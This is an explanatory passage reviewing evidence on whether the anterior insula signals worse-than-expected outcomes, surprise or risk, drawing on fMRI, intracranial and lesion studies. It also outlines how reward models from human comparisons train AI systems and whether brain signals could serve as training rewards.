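# Anterior insula responses to gains and losses, and whether they could train AI systems

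## The insula, prediction errors and reward models

The anterior insula is the front part of the insula, a region of cortex folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. It contributes to bodily feeling, emotion and attention, and it often becomes more active at outcome feedback, the moment a person learns the result of a choice or gamble. Neuroscientists disagree about whether this response signals an outcome that was worse than expected, surprise, risk, or the feeling the outcome produces. The dispute also matters for artificial intelligence. Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings, and *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes adding brain signals. To judge whether insula activity could be one of those signals, readers need some anatomy, one equation about learning, and an outline of how reward works in AI training.

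### Where the insula lies and what it connects to

The insula (Latin for "island") sits at the bottom of the lateral sulcus, the long groove on the side of each hemisphere, and parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes cover it, as Zinn, Habib and colleagues (2024) explain in *Uncovering Interoceptive Human Insular Lobe Function through Intraoperative Cortical Stimulation*. A smaller groove divides it into front and back parts. In *Resting-State Functional Connectivity Profile of Insular Subregions*, Ghaziri, Fei and colleagues (2024) count three short folds in the front part and two long ones in the back, all converging downward in a fan shape.

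The front of the insula connects mainly with the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, which helps to assign value to options, and with the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner wall of the hemisphere, which helps to monitor errors. The back projects mainly to areas that handle touch and movement, and a middle zone has some of both sets of connections. The insula also exchanges signals with the amygdala, a deep structure important for fear and emotional significance, and projects to the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry. These connections give the anterior insula access to information about the body, value and mistakes, which is one reason so many interpretations of its activity seem plausible.

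The anterior insula divides into an upper (dorsal) and a lower (ventral) region. *Roles of the Different Sub-Regions of the Insular Cortex in Various Phases* (Droutman, Bechara and Read, 2015) relies on an analysis by Chang and colleagues, who combined resting brain scans with a database of 4,393 imaging studies. In that analysis, the dorsal region tended to be active together with the anterior cingulate and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which are involved in attention and deliberate control. The ventral region tended to be active with the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex and a midbrain area rich in dopamine cells, and was associated with studies of emotion. The back of the insula was associated with pain, sensation and movement.

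These borders are somewhat uncertain. Maps based on cell structure and maps based on function agree only for the back of the insula. Many published experiments report just "anterior insula", so Droutman and colleagues had to use the coordinates to reassign old results. They place two peaks from a single experiment on risk in different regions, one dorsal and one ventral, although the peaks are only about 1.5 centimetres apart.

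More recent and much larger data support the idea of a patchwork. Kwon, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes*, pooled brain scans from 540 people who had felt pain, met pleasant or unpleasant stimuli, or done demanding mental tasks. They divided the insula into 6,012 small cubes. In 120 of these, all in the dorsal anterior insula, activity rose in all four kinds of study. Another 75, mostly at the very bottom of the front part, responded only to unpleasant stimuli, and 142 near the top and front responded only to the mental tasks. Four further datasets, with 608 people in all, reproduced the main pattern. So "the anterior insula responded" can refer to tissue that responds to quite different things, depending on where in the anterior insula the experimenter looked.

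### The reward prediction error

Leon Kamin showed in rats that pairing a cue with an outcome is not enough to produce learning. Once a rat has fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside the first. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) treats this result as the turning point after which psychologists put the difference between predicted and actual outcomes at the centre of learning theory.

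The simplest equation for that gap has two quantities. V is the reward a person or animal expects, and r is the reward that arrives. The reward prediction error, written with the Greek letter delta, is the difference:

δ = r − V

The learner then moves the old expectation part of the way towards the result:

V ← V + αδ

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far a single result shifts the expectation. Suppose a gamble pays 1 or 0, a person expects 0.6, and α is 0.25. If the gamble pays, the prediction error δ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the expectation rises to 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. If it does not pay, δ is −0.6, and the expectation falls to 0.45. A second win straight after the first would produce an error of only 0.3 for the same prize, because the person now expects 0.7.

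Researchers still use the rule in this simple form. For example, *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* starts each session at V = 0, counts a large reward as 1 and a small one as a fraction of that, computes δ for every trial, and measures how closely the dopamine measurements follow it. Insula studies take the same approach. Researchers can't observe a prediction error directly, so they infer it from a model of the person's learning and then look for brain activity that rises and falls with it.

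Dopamine research also made the idea of prediction errors well known. In the 1990s Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons they recorded in monkeys fired more at an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change when a fully expected reward arrived. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) describes later experiments that tested causation by manipulating dopamine neurons. Mice will press a lever to have their own dopamine neurons stimulated, and silencing those neurons can make an animal avoid a place. Once a cue reliably predicts a reward, the dopamine neurons respond to the cue instead of the reward, because the cue now carries the new information. Anyone studying outcome feedback therefore has to distinguish the moment of the cue from the moment of the result.

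### Signed and unsigned errors, gains and losses

A signed prediction error gives how much better or worse an outcome was than expected. An unsigned error gives only the size of the difference, and *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* treats it as a measure of surprise that controls how fast learning goes. *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation* notes that when a person is merely perceiving something, an event can be more or less surprising but never better or worse than expected, so the sign applies only when something is at stake.

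Experiments can easily confuse how bad an outcome is with how surprising it is. In the gamble above, the win gave an error of 0.4 and the loss an error of −0.6. The loss was both worse and more surprising, so a brain region that responded more strongly to it could be tracking either quantity. With an expectation of 0.2, the win gives an error of 0.8 and the loss −0.2, so a region that tracks surprise should respond more to the win. An experiment in which bad outcomes are also the rare ones cannot show which quantity the region tracks.

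The sign of an error is also distinct from its domain, meaning whether the person was playing for a gain or trying to avoid a loss. *Anatomical dissociation of intracerebral signals for reward and punishment prediction errors* (Gueguen, Lopez-Persem and colleagues, 2021) used a task with both domains. People chose between two symbols, winning one euro or nothing on gain trials and losing one euro or nothing on loss trials. The better symbol won 75% of the time on gain trials and lost 25% of the time on loss trials. The table shows the errors for someone who has learned these odds and picks the better symbol.

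| What happens | Expected (€) | Received (€) | Received minus expected | Punishment prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins the euro | +0.75 | +1 | +0.25 | none |
| Misses the gain | +0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | none |
| Escapes the loss | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Loses a euro | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 | +0.75 |

Missing the gain and losing a euro are both 0.75 below expectation. A region that signals "worse than expected" in general should respond to both, while a region that belongs to a separate system for learning from punishment should respond only to the lost euro. An experiment with only gain trials therefore provides little evidence about punishment.

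The last column uses the punishment prediction error, the punishment received minus the punishment expected, so it rises when the outcome is worse than expected. *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* uses the same convention. The sign convention varies between papers and sometimes within one. In their introduction, Gueguen and colleagues call an escaped punishment a positive error because the person ends up better off than expected. Readers comparing results therefore need to check whether a positive error means a better or worse outcome than expected.

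### What fMRI and intracranial EEG measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the electrical activity of neurons indirectly, through the changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow it seconds later. Its strength is that one scan covers the whole brain, including buried regions such as the insula. Ghaziri and colleagues, for instance, captured an image every two seconds, made up of three-millimetre cubes called voxels. Each voxel contains a great many neurons, and Kwon and colleagues caution that a voxel which seems selective for one kind of event probably holds a mixture of cells that respond to different kinds. Because the blood response is slow, the response to an expectation can overlap with the response to the result when the two come close together.

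Intracranial EEG records electrical activity from inside the skull. Surgeons implant the electrodes in people with epilepsy that drugs do not control, to find where their seizures start, and some patients agree to do experiments while the electrodes are in place. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026), a standard contact picks up the combined activity of neurons within roughly three to five millimetres, with a signal-to-noise ratio ten to a hundred times that of scalp electrodes. Researchers often analyse activity between 50 and 150 cycles per second because it correlates with both the firing of nearby neurons and the fMRI signal. The method can track changes within a fraction of a second, but only where a surgeon had a medical reason to place an electrode. Gueguen and colleagues recorded from 1,694 sites in 20 patients,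 and 83 of those sites were in the anterior insula.

### How human comparisons train an AI system

AI training has its own version of r. When a program learns to play a game, the score can serve as the reward. No such score exists for how helpful a medical answer is or how tactful a letter is, so developers build one from human judgements. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Then they train the AI system to produce answers that get high numbers.

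People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that their comparisons also tend to be more reliable. These comparisons are still opinions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree, that instructions, culture and time pressure all influence the choice, and that a rater may reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong.

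The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns scores into predicted choices. *Users as Annotators* (2025) sets it out in full. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then d is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 0.73. If the person chooses A, the prediction was too low by 0.27, and the fitting procedure moves the two scores apart in proportion to that error. If the person chooses B, the prediction was too high by 0.73, and the procedure lowers A's score relative to B's by a larger amount. This is also learning from prediction error, but the error is in predicting a rater's choice rather than the amount of reward. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as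 the model allows.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the reward model a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute amount of value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise says that comparisons can identify only relative rewards. Developers often build the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number.

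In the second stage of training, the reward model is held fixed. The AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a penalty that developers usually add, which grows as the system's outputs drift away from those of a reference copy made before this stage. Without a restraint like this, the system could start producing answers unlike any that people compared, where the scores are least reliable. Developers can also repeat the cycle. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) summarises a version in which they collect new comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, refit the reward model and train again.

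Human raters are no longer the only source of reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers alongside ordinary annotators. For AI feedback, Donoso cites 2022 work by Bai and colleagues, who had a language model judge pairs of answers against a short list of principles written by people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also mentions rule-level labels, which record whether an answer follows one particular instruction. A task verifier runs code against tests or compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, and it can supply the reward without a reward model.

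A brain signal would therefore have to compete with automatic checkers as well as human ratings. When a program can check an answer, a reader's reaction to it isn't needed. A brain signal might help, if at all, with taste, tone, trust and harm, where no such program exists and ratings may leave out part of what people care about. Donoso makes roughly this argument and lists the insula among the brain regions worth recording for this purpose.

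It is still unclear what the anterior insula's response to outcome feedback means. *Asymmetric coding of reward prediction errors in human insula* describes the evidence as conflicting, with support for both signed and unsigned errors. Competing accounts explain the response in terms of risk or felt emotion. It is also unclear whether the response could be a training target, a quantity that training pushes an AI system to raise, lower or match. Developers would need to know whether the signal marks disappointment, surprise or risk before they could choose which direction to push.

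## The case that the anterior insula signals worse-than-expected outcomes

Learning theory has trouble explaining why people keep avoiding a loss once they avoid it every time, because no reward or punishment then arrives to maintain the habit. In 2006, Hackjin Kim, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty studied this problem by scanning 16 people who were playing for money. Their paper, *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, is mostly about the orbitofrontal cortex, but it also reports that activity in the insula, on both sides of the brain, followed an aversive prediction error. Activity rose when a loss came unexpectedly and fell when an expected loss did not come, as expected of a region that signals worse-than-expected outcomes.

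Each participant started with $35 and chose repeatedly between two abstract pictures. On reward trials, the better picture won a dollar 60% of the time and the worse one 30%. On avoidance trials, the pictures prevented the loss of a dollar with the same odds. Neutral trials, which showed a scrambled picture of a dollar bill, controlled for seeing feedback and pressing a button. Kim and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices, computed an error for every trial, and searched the brain for activity that correlated with it. On avoidance trials, they found this activity in the insula and in parts of the thalamus, midbrain and medial prefrontal cortex. On reward trials, they found it in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that includes the nucleus accumbens.

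This evidence for separate gain and loss learning systems has two gaps. The direct comparison between reward errors and avoidance errors found a difference only in the ventral striatum, so there was no evidence that the insula responded more to one kind of error than the other. The analysis also attributed to prediction error any activity that either the error or the outcome could explain, so a region that became more active after every loss, expected or not, could have appeared to signal prediction errors.

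### Recordings from inside the insula

Gueguen and colleagues filled much of both gaps by recording from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients. Their task used 75/25 odds of winning or losing one euro. Each 96-trial session mixed gain pairs with loss pairs and showed each pair 24 times. The patients learned equally well from gain and loss pairs, choosing the better symbol about 71% of the time, but they took longer over the loss pairs, averaging 1.09 seconds compared with 0.70 for the gain pairs.

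To estimate what each patient expected, the researchers used Q-learning, which applies the prediction-error rule to each symbol separately. Every symbol has its own expected value, Q, which starts at zero. A second formula turns the values of two symbols, A and B, into a probability of choosing A:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Q_A − Q_B)/τ))

The temperature τ sets how random the choices are. If the two symbols have values of 0.75 and 0.25 and τ is 0.25, the chance of choosing the better symbol is 0.88. A higher temperature moves that chance towards 0.5.

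This basic model predicted that patients would do better with gains than with losses, because a good player keeps receiving the win, which strengthens the choice, but rarely experiences the loss that the choice avoids. The patients showed no such gap, so the researchers added a tendency to repeat the previous choice for the same pair. The revised model accounted for 87% of the differences between patients in reward learning and 83% in punishment learning.

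The next analysis measured how strongly gamma activity (50 to 150 cycles per second) rose with the model's error across trials, at each recording site and moment. Across the 83 anterior insula sites, gamma activity followed punishment prediction errors more strongly than reward prediction errors from 0.23 to 0.70 seconds after the outcome appeared. The same difference lasted longer in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, gamma activity followed reward errors more strongly.

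Gueguen and colleagues then split the prediction error into its two parts. After the outcome appeared on loss trials, anterior insula activity rose with the punishment received and fell with the punishment expected, so a simple reaction to losing money cannot explain it. Before the outcome appeared, activity was instead higher when the patient had more reason to expect a loss. fMRI can easily blur these two phases together because its signal is slower.

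The insula's response before an outcome may also matter for learning. *Individual differences in insular sensitivity during loss anticipation predict avoidance learning*, an fMRI study of people waiting for possible monetary losses, links a stronger insula response during the wait to how people learn to avoid losses. This supports a role for the insula in learning about losses, but because the result concerns the response before the outcome, it doesn't show that the insula signals when an outcome is worse than expected.

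The preference for punishment errors held up when the researchers removed sites with epileptic activity and when they accounted for each trial's position in the session. But the preference was small. The slopes for the two kinds of error differed by 0.06, on a scale where 1 would mean that activity rose by one standard deviation for each standard deviation of error. The statistics also treated the recording sites as the sample, although many sites came from the same patient, so the results are a weaker guide to people in general than a sample of 83 normally would be. The timings are approximate because the researchers smoothed the signal over a quarter of a second.

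### Why the division follows gains and losses

Gueguen and colleagues argue against describing these results as a division between good news and bad news. If brain regions divided by the sign of the prediction error, one group would become more active whenever things went better than expected and the other whenever they went worse. Activity would then look the same after a missed gain as after a loss, and the same after a win as after an avoided loss, so the brain would have trouble distinguishing the two outcomes in each pair.

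In the recordings, activity in all four regions tended to rise with both kinds of error, though the regions differed in which kind they followed more closely. On loss trials, the anterior insula was more active when the patient lost a euro than when the patient avoided the loss. On gain trials, it tended to be slightly less active when the patient missed the euro than when the patient won it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it signalled disappointing results in general. The evidence therefore favours the narrower claim that the anterior insula responds when there is more punishment than the person expected, and not when a hoped-for gain fails to arrive.

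The same reasoning may explain why some earlier studies found reward and punishment signals all over the brain. In their tasks every outcome was either a reward or a punishment, so not getting one meant getting the other, and both systems could respond to every outcome. Gueguen and colleagues instead compared each outcome with getting nothing.

The limits on how neurons fire provide another argument for having two systems. Palminteri and Pessiglione, in *Opponent Brain Systems for Reward and Punishment Learning*, point out that a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times a second. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so they can signal a large unexpected reward by firing much more but have very little room to signal a large unexpected punishment by firing less. A second set of neurons that fires more for punishment would solve the problem. Drug studies partly fit this idea, since raising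 dopamine levels improves learning from reward almost every time but has inconsistent effects on learning from punishment. The insula is only one candidate for the second system. Palminteri and Pessiglione also consider the amygdala, the chemical messenger serotonin, a separate population of dopamine neurons, and the possibility that pauses in dopamine firing are enough on their own.

### Feedback as value and as information

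Losing money is both unpleasant and informative. Jessup and O'Doherty (2014), in *Distinguishing informational from value-related encoding of rewarding and punishing outcomes*, tried to separate the two. A value signal should depend on how much the outcome is worth to the person, so losing five dollars should affect it more than losing one. An informational signal depends only on whether the outcome was a reward or a punishment. They found both signals in the anterior insula. The value signals appeared to respond selectively to punishing feedback, whereas the informational signals responded to both rewarding and punishing feedback.

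This result helps the worse-than-expected account because an insula response to a win need not count against a punishment signal in the same region. The win may be driving the informational component. Other fMRI work supports that component. *Prefrontal Neural Activity When Feedback Is Not Relevant to Adjust Performance* found that the anterior insula was more active after both positive and negative feedback than after feedback that carried no information. *The benefits of negative yet informative feedback* found more anterior insula activity when feedback was informative than when it only confirmed what people had done. When it compared negative with positive feedback, it found a difference only in the posterior insula.

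An experimenter who sees the anterior insula respond to a loss therefore can't assume that the badness of the loss caused the response. *Common Neural Mechanisms Underlying Reversal Learning by Reward and Punishment* partly addresses this problem by comparing wrong choices that led to a mild electric shock with wrong choices that led to nothing. Participants could tell from either outcome that they had chosen wrongly, but the insula on both sides was more active after the shock. It is uncertain how much of that difference came from the sensation of the shock, which would activate parts of the insula whether or not the person had expected it.

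### Pain

Painful stimuli are useful here because researchers can make them stronger or weaker than expected while still causing pain. Horing and Büchel (2022), in *The human insula processes both modality-independent and pain-selective learning signals*, scanned 47 people as they learned which of four events each of two pictures predicted: mild or strong painful heat, or a moderately or very loud sound. The pairings changed without warning, so errors were frequent. On each trial, participants said which event they expected, and the researchers calculated the error from that answer instead of inferring it from a learning model.

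In the upper part of the *posterior* insula, close to where activity follows the intensity of pain itself, activity rose when pain was stronger than expected and fell when it was weaker. The anterior insula responded to the size of the error, whether the stimulus was stronger or weaker than expected. It did so for both heat and sound, and about as strongly when a person expected one and received the other. In a smaller result that favours the worse-than-expected account, some patches of the anterior insula next to this surprise-related area followed a signed error for sound, with more activity when the noise was louder than expected.

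Two experiments also point to the posterior insula. In *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, people received pleasant or unpleasant liquids. The paper mentions, without showing the data, that more posterior regions of the insula responded preferentially to outcomes that were worse than predicted. *Insular cortex processes aversive somatosensory information and is crucial for threat learning* tested the posterior insula's causal role in mice. Switching it off during a footshock reduced the animals' immediate fear behaviour and impaired their memory of the threat a day later.

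Studies of pain therefore give good evidence that the insula helps animals and people learn from bad outcomes, but rather poor evidence that the anterior part carries the signed error. The second point is less certain because, as Horing and Büchel caution, both of their stimuli were unpleasant, so unpleasantness and the power to grab attention went together throughout. A region that responds to punishment might respond even to pain that is milder than expected, because it is still pain.

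*The effect of concurrent reward on aversive information processing in the brain* found that delivering a reward together with a shock did not reduce the response to the shock in a set of pain-related regions that included the anterior insula. If the insula followed the overall value of an outcome, the reward should have reduced its response. The result fits a separate channel for punishment, although failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

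### What happens when the insula is damaged

Brain scans and electrodes can show what activity accompanies a loss, but not whether people need that activity to learn. *Critical Roles for Anterior Insula and Dorsal Striatum in Punishment-Based Avoidance Learning* (Palminteri, Justo and colleagues, 2012) tested this in patients with brain tumours, using a learning task with monetary gains and losses. Patients with tumours in the insula were worse at learning to avoid losses than patients with tumours elsewhere, but their learning from gains was spared. This is the best single reason to think that the insula's response to losses helps people learn to avoid them. The paper reports an impairment, although a news item from the French medical research institute Inserm, *The carrot or the stick?*, said that such patients "could not learn by punishment".

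Palminteri and colleagues also used a computational model to identify the impairment, and the insula patients were best described as giving losses less weight. Suppose losing a euro counts as −0.5 in someone's learning instead of −1. The symbol that loses 25% of the time ends up with a value of −0.125 and the one that loses 75% of the time with −0.375, so the difference between them is 0.25 instead of 0.5. With a temperature of 0.25, the chance of picking the safer symbol falls from 0.88 to 0.73, and more practice will not restore it. If the person instead had a low learning rate, they would learn more slowly but eventually reach 0.88.

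The researchers also tested people in the early stages of Huntington's disease, before symptoms appear, when the damage is mainly in the dorsal striatum. They too had trouble with losses and not gains, but in the model this was explained by more random choices (a higher temperature). The researchers therefore suggest that the anterior insula helps people learn how bad an option is and the dorsal striatum helps them choose between bad options. These two roles are hard to tell apart, because only the further details of a model can separate them. In the simplest Q-learning model, with values that start at zero, halving the size of every loss has exactly the same effect on choices between loss symbols as doubling the temperature for those choices.

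Palminteri and Pessiglione also point out that most of the deficits researchers have modelled, in both drug and lesion studies, affect how much an outcome counts or how random the choices are, rather than the learning rate. The damage may therefore change how bad a loss is for the person without changing the learning process. If so, the insula would be necessary for losses to count fully, but this would not show that it computes a prediction error.

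Other lesion studies are harder to reconcile with the idea that the insula is specialised for punishment. *The Insula and Evaluative Processes* found that people with insula damage reported less arousal than other brain-injured patients when they looked at both pleasant and unpleasant pictures. In *A selective role for right insula—basal ganglia circuits in appetitive stimulus processing* (2012), patients with damage on the right side liked positive images less and spent less time looking at them, but still worked to avoid images they disliked. Neither study tested learning from outcomes, and the second also involved damage to the basal ganglia, so they do not directly contradict the tumour results, but they make it unlikely that the insula as a whole deals only with bad things.

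### Responses to gains, and the moving reference point

The most obvious objection to the account is that the anterior insula may react to any money on the screen, and react more when the event is rarer. In the recordings by Gueguen and colleagues that support the account, reward prediction errors also raised anterior insula activity, though less than punishment prediction errors did. A region that reacted more to rarer events would show much the same pattern, because the patients learned and so won more often than they lost. With correct choices at 71%, about 61% of gain trials would have paid a euro and about 39% of loss trials would have cost one.

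Gueguen and colleagues answer with evidence from other studies. They cite Seymour and colleagues, who found that the anterior insula responded to punishment even though severe punishments were more common than mild ones, and Petrovic and colleagues, who used gambles that matched rewards and punishments. They also cite the tumour patients, who could still learn from gains. If the damaged region merely registered striking events, that learning should have been impaired too.

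Their own data also provide limited evidence that the anterior insula doesn't follow surprise alone. For a player who has learned the odds, missing a gain is a bigger surprise than winning (an error of 0.75 against 0.25), so a region that followed only surprise should be more active after the miss. The anterior insula tended to be less active. The evidence is limited because the analysis pooled early and late trials, and early in a session, when expectations are still near zero, the win is the bigger surprise.

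Gueguen and colleagues describe the division between reward and punishment regions, including the anterior insula, as partial. They suggest that each region contains neurons of both kinds in different proportions. This mixture might also help explain the conflicting reports of signed and unsigned errors that *Asymmetric coding of reward prediction errors in human insula* aims to resolve. The brain could still tell gains from losses by comparing how active the regions are.

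A second complication is that "gain" and "loss" depend on what a person compares the outcome with. A person may treat missing an expected win as a loss and avoiding an expected loss as a win. Kim and colleagues found some evidence of this in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, where activity rose similarly after wins and avoided losses, and fell similarly after losses and missed gains.

Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, put the idea into an equation. Their model learns the average value V of each pair of symbols and subtracts it from the result before comparing the result with the expected value Q of the chosen symbol:

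δ = (r − V) − Q

In their task, a gain pair paid 50 cents or nothing and a loss pair cost 50 cents or nothing, so someone who chose at random would average +25 cents on gain pairs and −25 cents on loss pairs. Relative to these averages, a missed gain is 0 − 25 = −25 cents, and a loss is −50 + 25 = −25 cents. Winning and avoiding a loss are both +25 cents. On this scale, a missed gain is as bad as a loss, and the distinction between gain and loss pairs disappears.

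The 28 participants behaved as if they had partly adopted this scale. This was clearest for pairs where the researchers also showed what the unchosen symbol would have paid, which makes the pair's average easier to learn. When participants later chose among the symbols from these pairs, they preferred the better symbol of a loss pair, worth −12.5 cents on average, to the worse symbol of a gain pair, worth +12.5 cents.

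The anterior insula's response also changed with what participants saw. When they saw only the result of their own choice, as the epilepsy patients did, it responded to losses. When they also saw the result of the option they had passed up, it stopped responding to losses, and the ventral striatum began to respond to successful avoidance. The paper's explanation is that once a person has a clear reference point, the reward system can handle avoidance and the separate punishment system is no longer needed. If that is right, losing the same 50 cents can produce an anterior insula response or none, depending on whether the person also sees the result of the other option.

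## The case that it signals surprise or risk, whether the outcome is good or bad

Most of the evidence for a worse-than-expected signal comes from matching brain activity to the errors that a learning model predicts. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean doubted that this could establish what a brain region does. In *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* (2008), they simulated a published decision-making experiment and plotted the reward on each trial alongside the reward prediction errors from two learning rules. The three lines nearly coincided, so a region that only registered the payouts would have looked like one that computes prediction errors. Researchers could not conclude much from a poor match either, because their guess about how people form expectations might be wrong.

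Caplin and Dean proposed identifying the properties that every reward prediction error signal must have, however people value the prizes and form their expectations, and then testing for them in the data. Activity in the anterior insula lacked these properties. This result is the starting point for a second account of the region, in which it responds to how surprising an outcome is, or to how far the outcome departs from the expected risk. On this account, a windfall and a disaster can produce the same response, so nobody could tell from the response alone which had happened.

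### Three conditions for any reward prediction error

The test uses gambles with two possible results. Write A(win, p) for the average activity when a gamble with chance p of winning pays out, and A(loss, p) for the average activity when the same gamble loses. A reward prediction error signal has to meet three conditions for any two chances p and q:

- **Prize condition.** If a win produces more activity than a loss in one gamble, it does so in every gamble that can produce both: A(win, p) > A(loss, p) implies A(win, q) > A(loss, q).
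- **Odds condition.** If a win produces more activity in one gamble than in another, so does a loss: A(win, p) > A(win, q) implies A(loss, p) > A(loss, q).
- **Certainty condition.** A sure win and a sure loss produce the same activity: A(win, 1) = A(loss, 0).

The prize condition follows because the better prize stays better whatever the odds. The odds condition follows because better odds raise the expectation, which shifts the error in the same direction for both results. The certainty condition follows because a person who knows exactly what is coming makes no error, however good or bad the result. Dean (2010), in *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience*, shows these conditions on a graph of activity against the chance of winning, with one line for wins and one for losses. The lines must not cross, they must slope the same way, and their endpoints (the sure win and the sure loss)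 must be at the same height.

Caplin (2010) presents a theorem for two prizes in *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*. If activity meets all three conditions, one can assign a reward to each prize and an expectation to each gamble so that activity rises with the reward and falls with the expectation. If activity breaks any condition, no such assignment exists. With three or more prizes, the conditions are still necessary but no longer sufficient.

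The numbers below are made up, in arbitrary units. Region A passes and Region B fails.

| Chance of winning | Region A after a win | Region A after a loss | Region B after a win | Region B after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 4 | – | 4 |
| 25% | 10 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 75% | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 100% | 4 | – | 4 | – |

In Region A, a win always produces more activity than a loss, both columns fall as the odds improve, and the two sure results both give 4. The uneven steps between the numbers don't matter because the test assumes no particular formula. Region B breaks the prize condition because the win produces more activity at 25% but the loss produces more at 75%. It also breaks the odds condition, since the win column falls as the odds improve while the loss column rises. It does meet the certainty condition.

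Region B behaves like a signal of salience, meaning how strongly an event stands out, whether it is good or bad. Caplin and Dean predicted this pattern. A prize is startling when it had a 1% chance but not when it had a 99% chance, so a salience signal ranks the same two prizes differently depending on the odds of the gamble. They also considered a region that responds only to the reward received, which breaks the certainty condition because it responds differently to a sure win and a sure loss. The test can therefore identify a region that reacts to every loss, expected or not, a possibility that the 2006 avoidance study by Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty left open.

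The conditions apply equally to a signal that rises for bad surprises and falls for good ones. Subtracting each of Region A's numbers from 10 gives a region that responds most to unexpected losses. Its lines still don't cross, both now slope upwards, and the sure results still match. So a region that signalled "worse than expected" on a single scale would meet the conditions. Failing them counts against that signal as much as against the more familiar one that rises for good news.

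### How the anterior insula failed

Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) applied the conditions to fMRI data in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*. Presentations by Caplin and Dean from the same year describe the experiment. Twelve people chose repeatedly between two lotteries. The lotteries of interest had a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning five dollars and otherwise lost five dollars. Participants began with $100, and every trial changed that amount. The five lotteries give eight possible combinations of lottery and result, because the 0% and 100% lotteries each have only one possible result. The researchers estimated the average response to each combination from 2,975 trials.

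Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, met all three conditions. Activity in the anterior insula did not, and Rutledge and colleagues concluded that no reward prediction error model can explain it. After further analysis, they suggested that anterior insula activity might instead be related to the salience of an outcome.

If the anterior insula signals salience, it should fail the prize and odds conditions, as Region B does, but meet the certainty condition. The further analysis matters because that failure alone would leave other possibilities open. For example, a region might become more active after unexpected losses but stay flat after every win, perhaps because its resting activity was too low to fall any further. Its loss line would rise with the odds while its win line did not, so it would also fail the odds condition, even though it responded only to losses.

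The insula's failure is in one respect stronger evidence than the striatum's pass. A region passes the certainty condition if its responses to a sure win and a sure loss show no detectable difference, and noisy data make differences harder to detect. Failing requires a departure from the conditions clear enough to stand out from the noise. But the analysis Caplin describes treated all the trials as if they came from one person, so its results are better evidence about these twelve people than about people in general. The test also assumes that the value of a prize and the expectation attached to a lottery stay the same throughout the experiment.

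A response that passes may still not be a single, simple signal. In the nucleus accumbens, Caplin found signs that the overall response might combine two signals that differ in timing and size. The anterior insula's response could also be a combination.

Later work shows how demanding the conditions are. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues, 2012) applied them to magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. It identified a matching signal while people gambled, but analysed it at the level of the sensors, so the result does not tie the signal to the insula or any other region. *Omissions of Threat Trigger Subjective Relief and Prediction Error-Like Signaling* (Willems) adapted the conditions to shocks that people expected but did not receive. The response to a missing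 shock should be larger when the shock would have been stronger, larger when it was more likely, and absent when the person knew what would happen. Several brain regions met some of these conditions, but none of the regions chosen for the test met all three.

The reviewers of that study objected that participants had reason to stop believing the stated shock probabilities, which differed from the real ones. Only 11 participants, about a third, showed skin responses that increased with every step in the stated probability. The certainty condition was also a problem because it required comparing a sure shock with a sure absence of one, and the shock itself affects the scan. Money avoids this last problem because seeing a loss on a screen is physically much like seeing a win, so the experiment by Rutledge and colleagues is the cleaner test.

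Evidence unrelated to winning and losing also supports the surprise account. *Disentangling predictive processing in the brain* (2021) pooled imaging studies in which events violated people's predictions and found that the insula was among the regions that responded consistently. Few of those studies were about bodily sensation, so the insula's role in sensing the body does not fully explain the result. The striatum did not respond consistently in the same analysis, which is roughly what one would expect if the striatum follows reward and the insula follows surprise of many kinds.

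### Recordings from single sites
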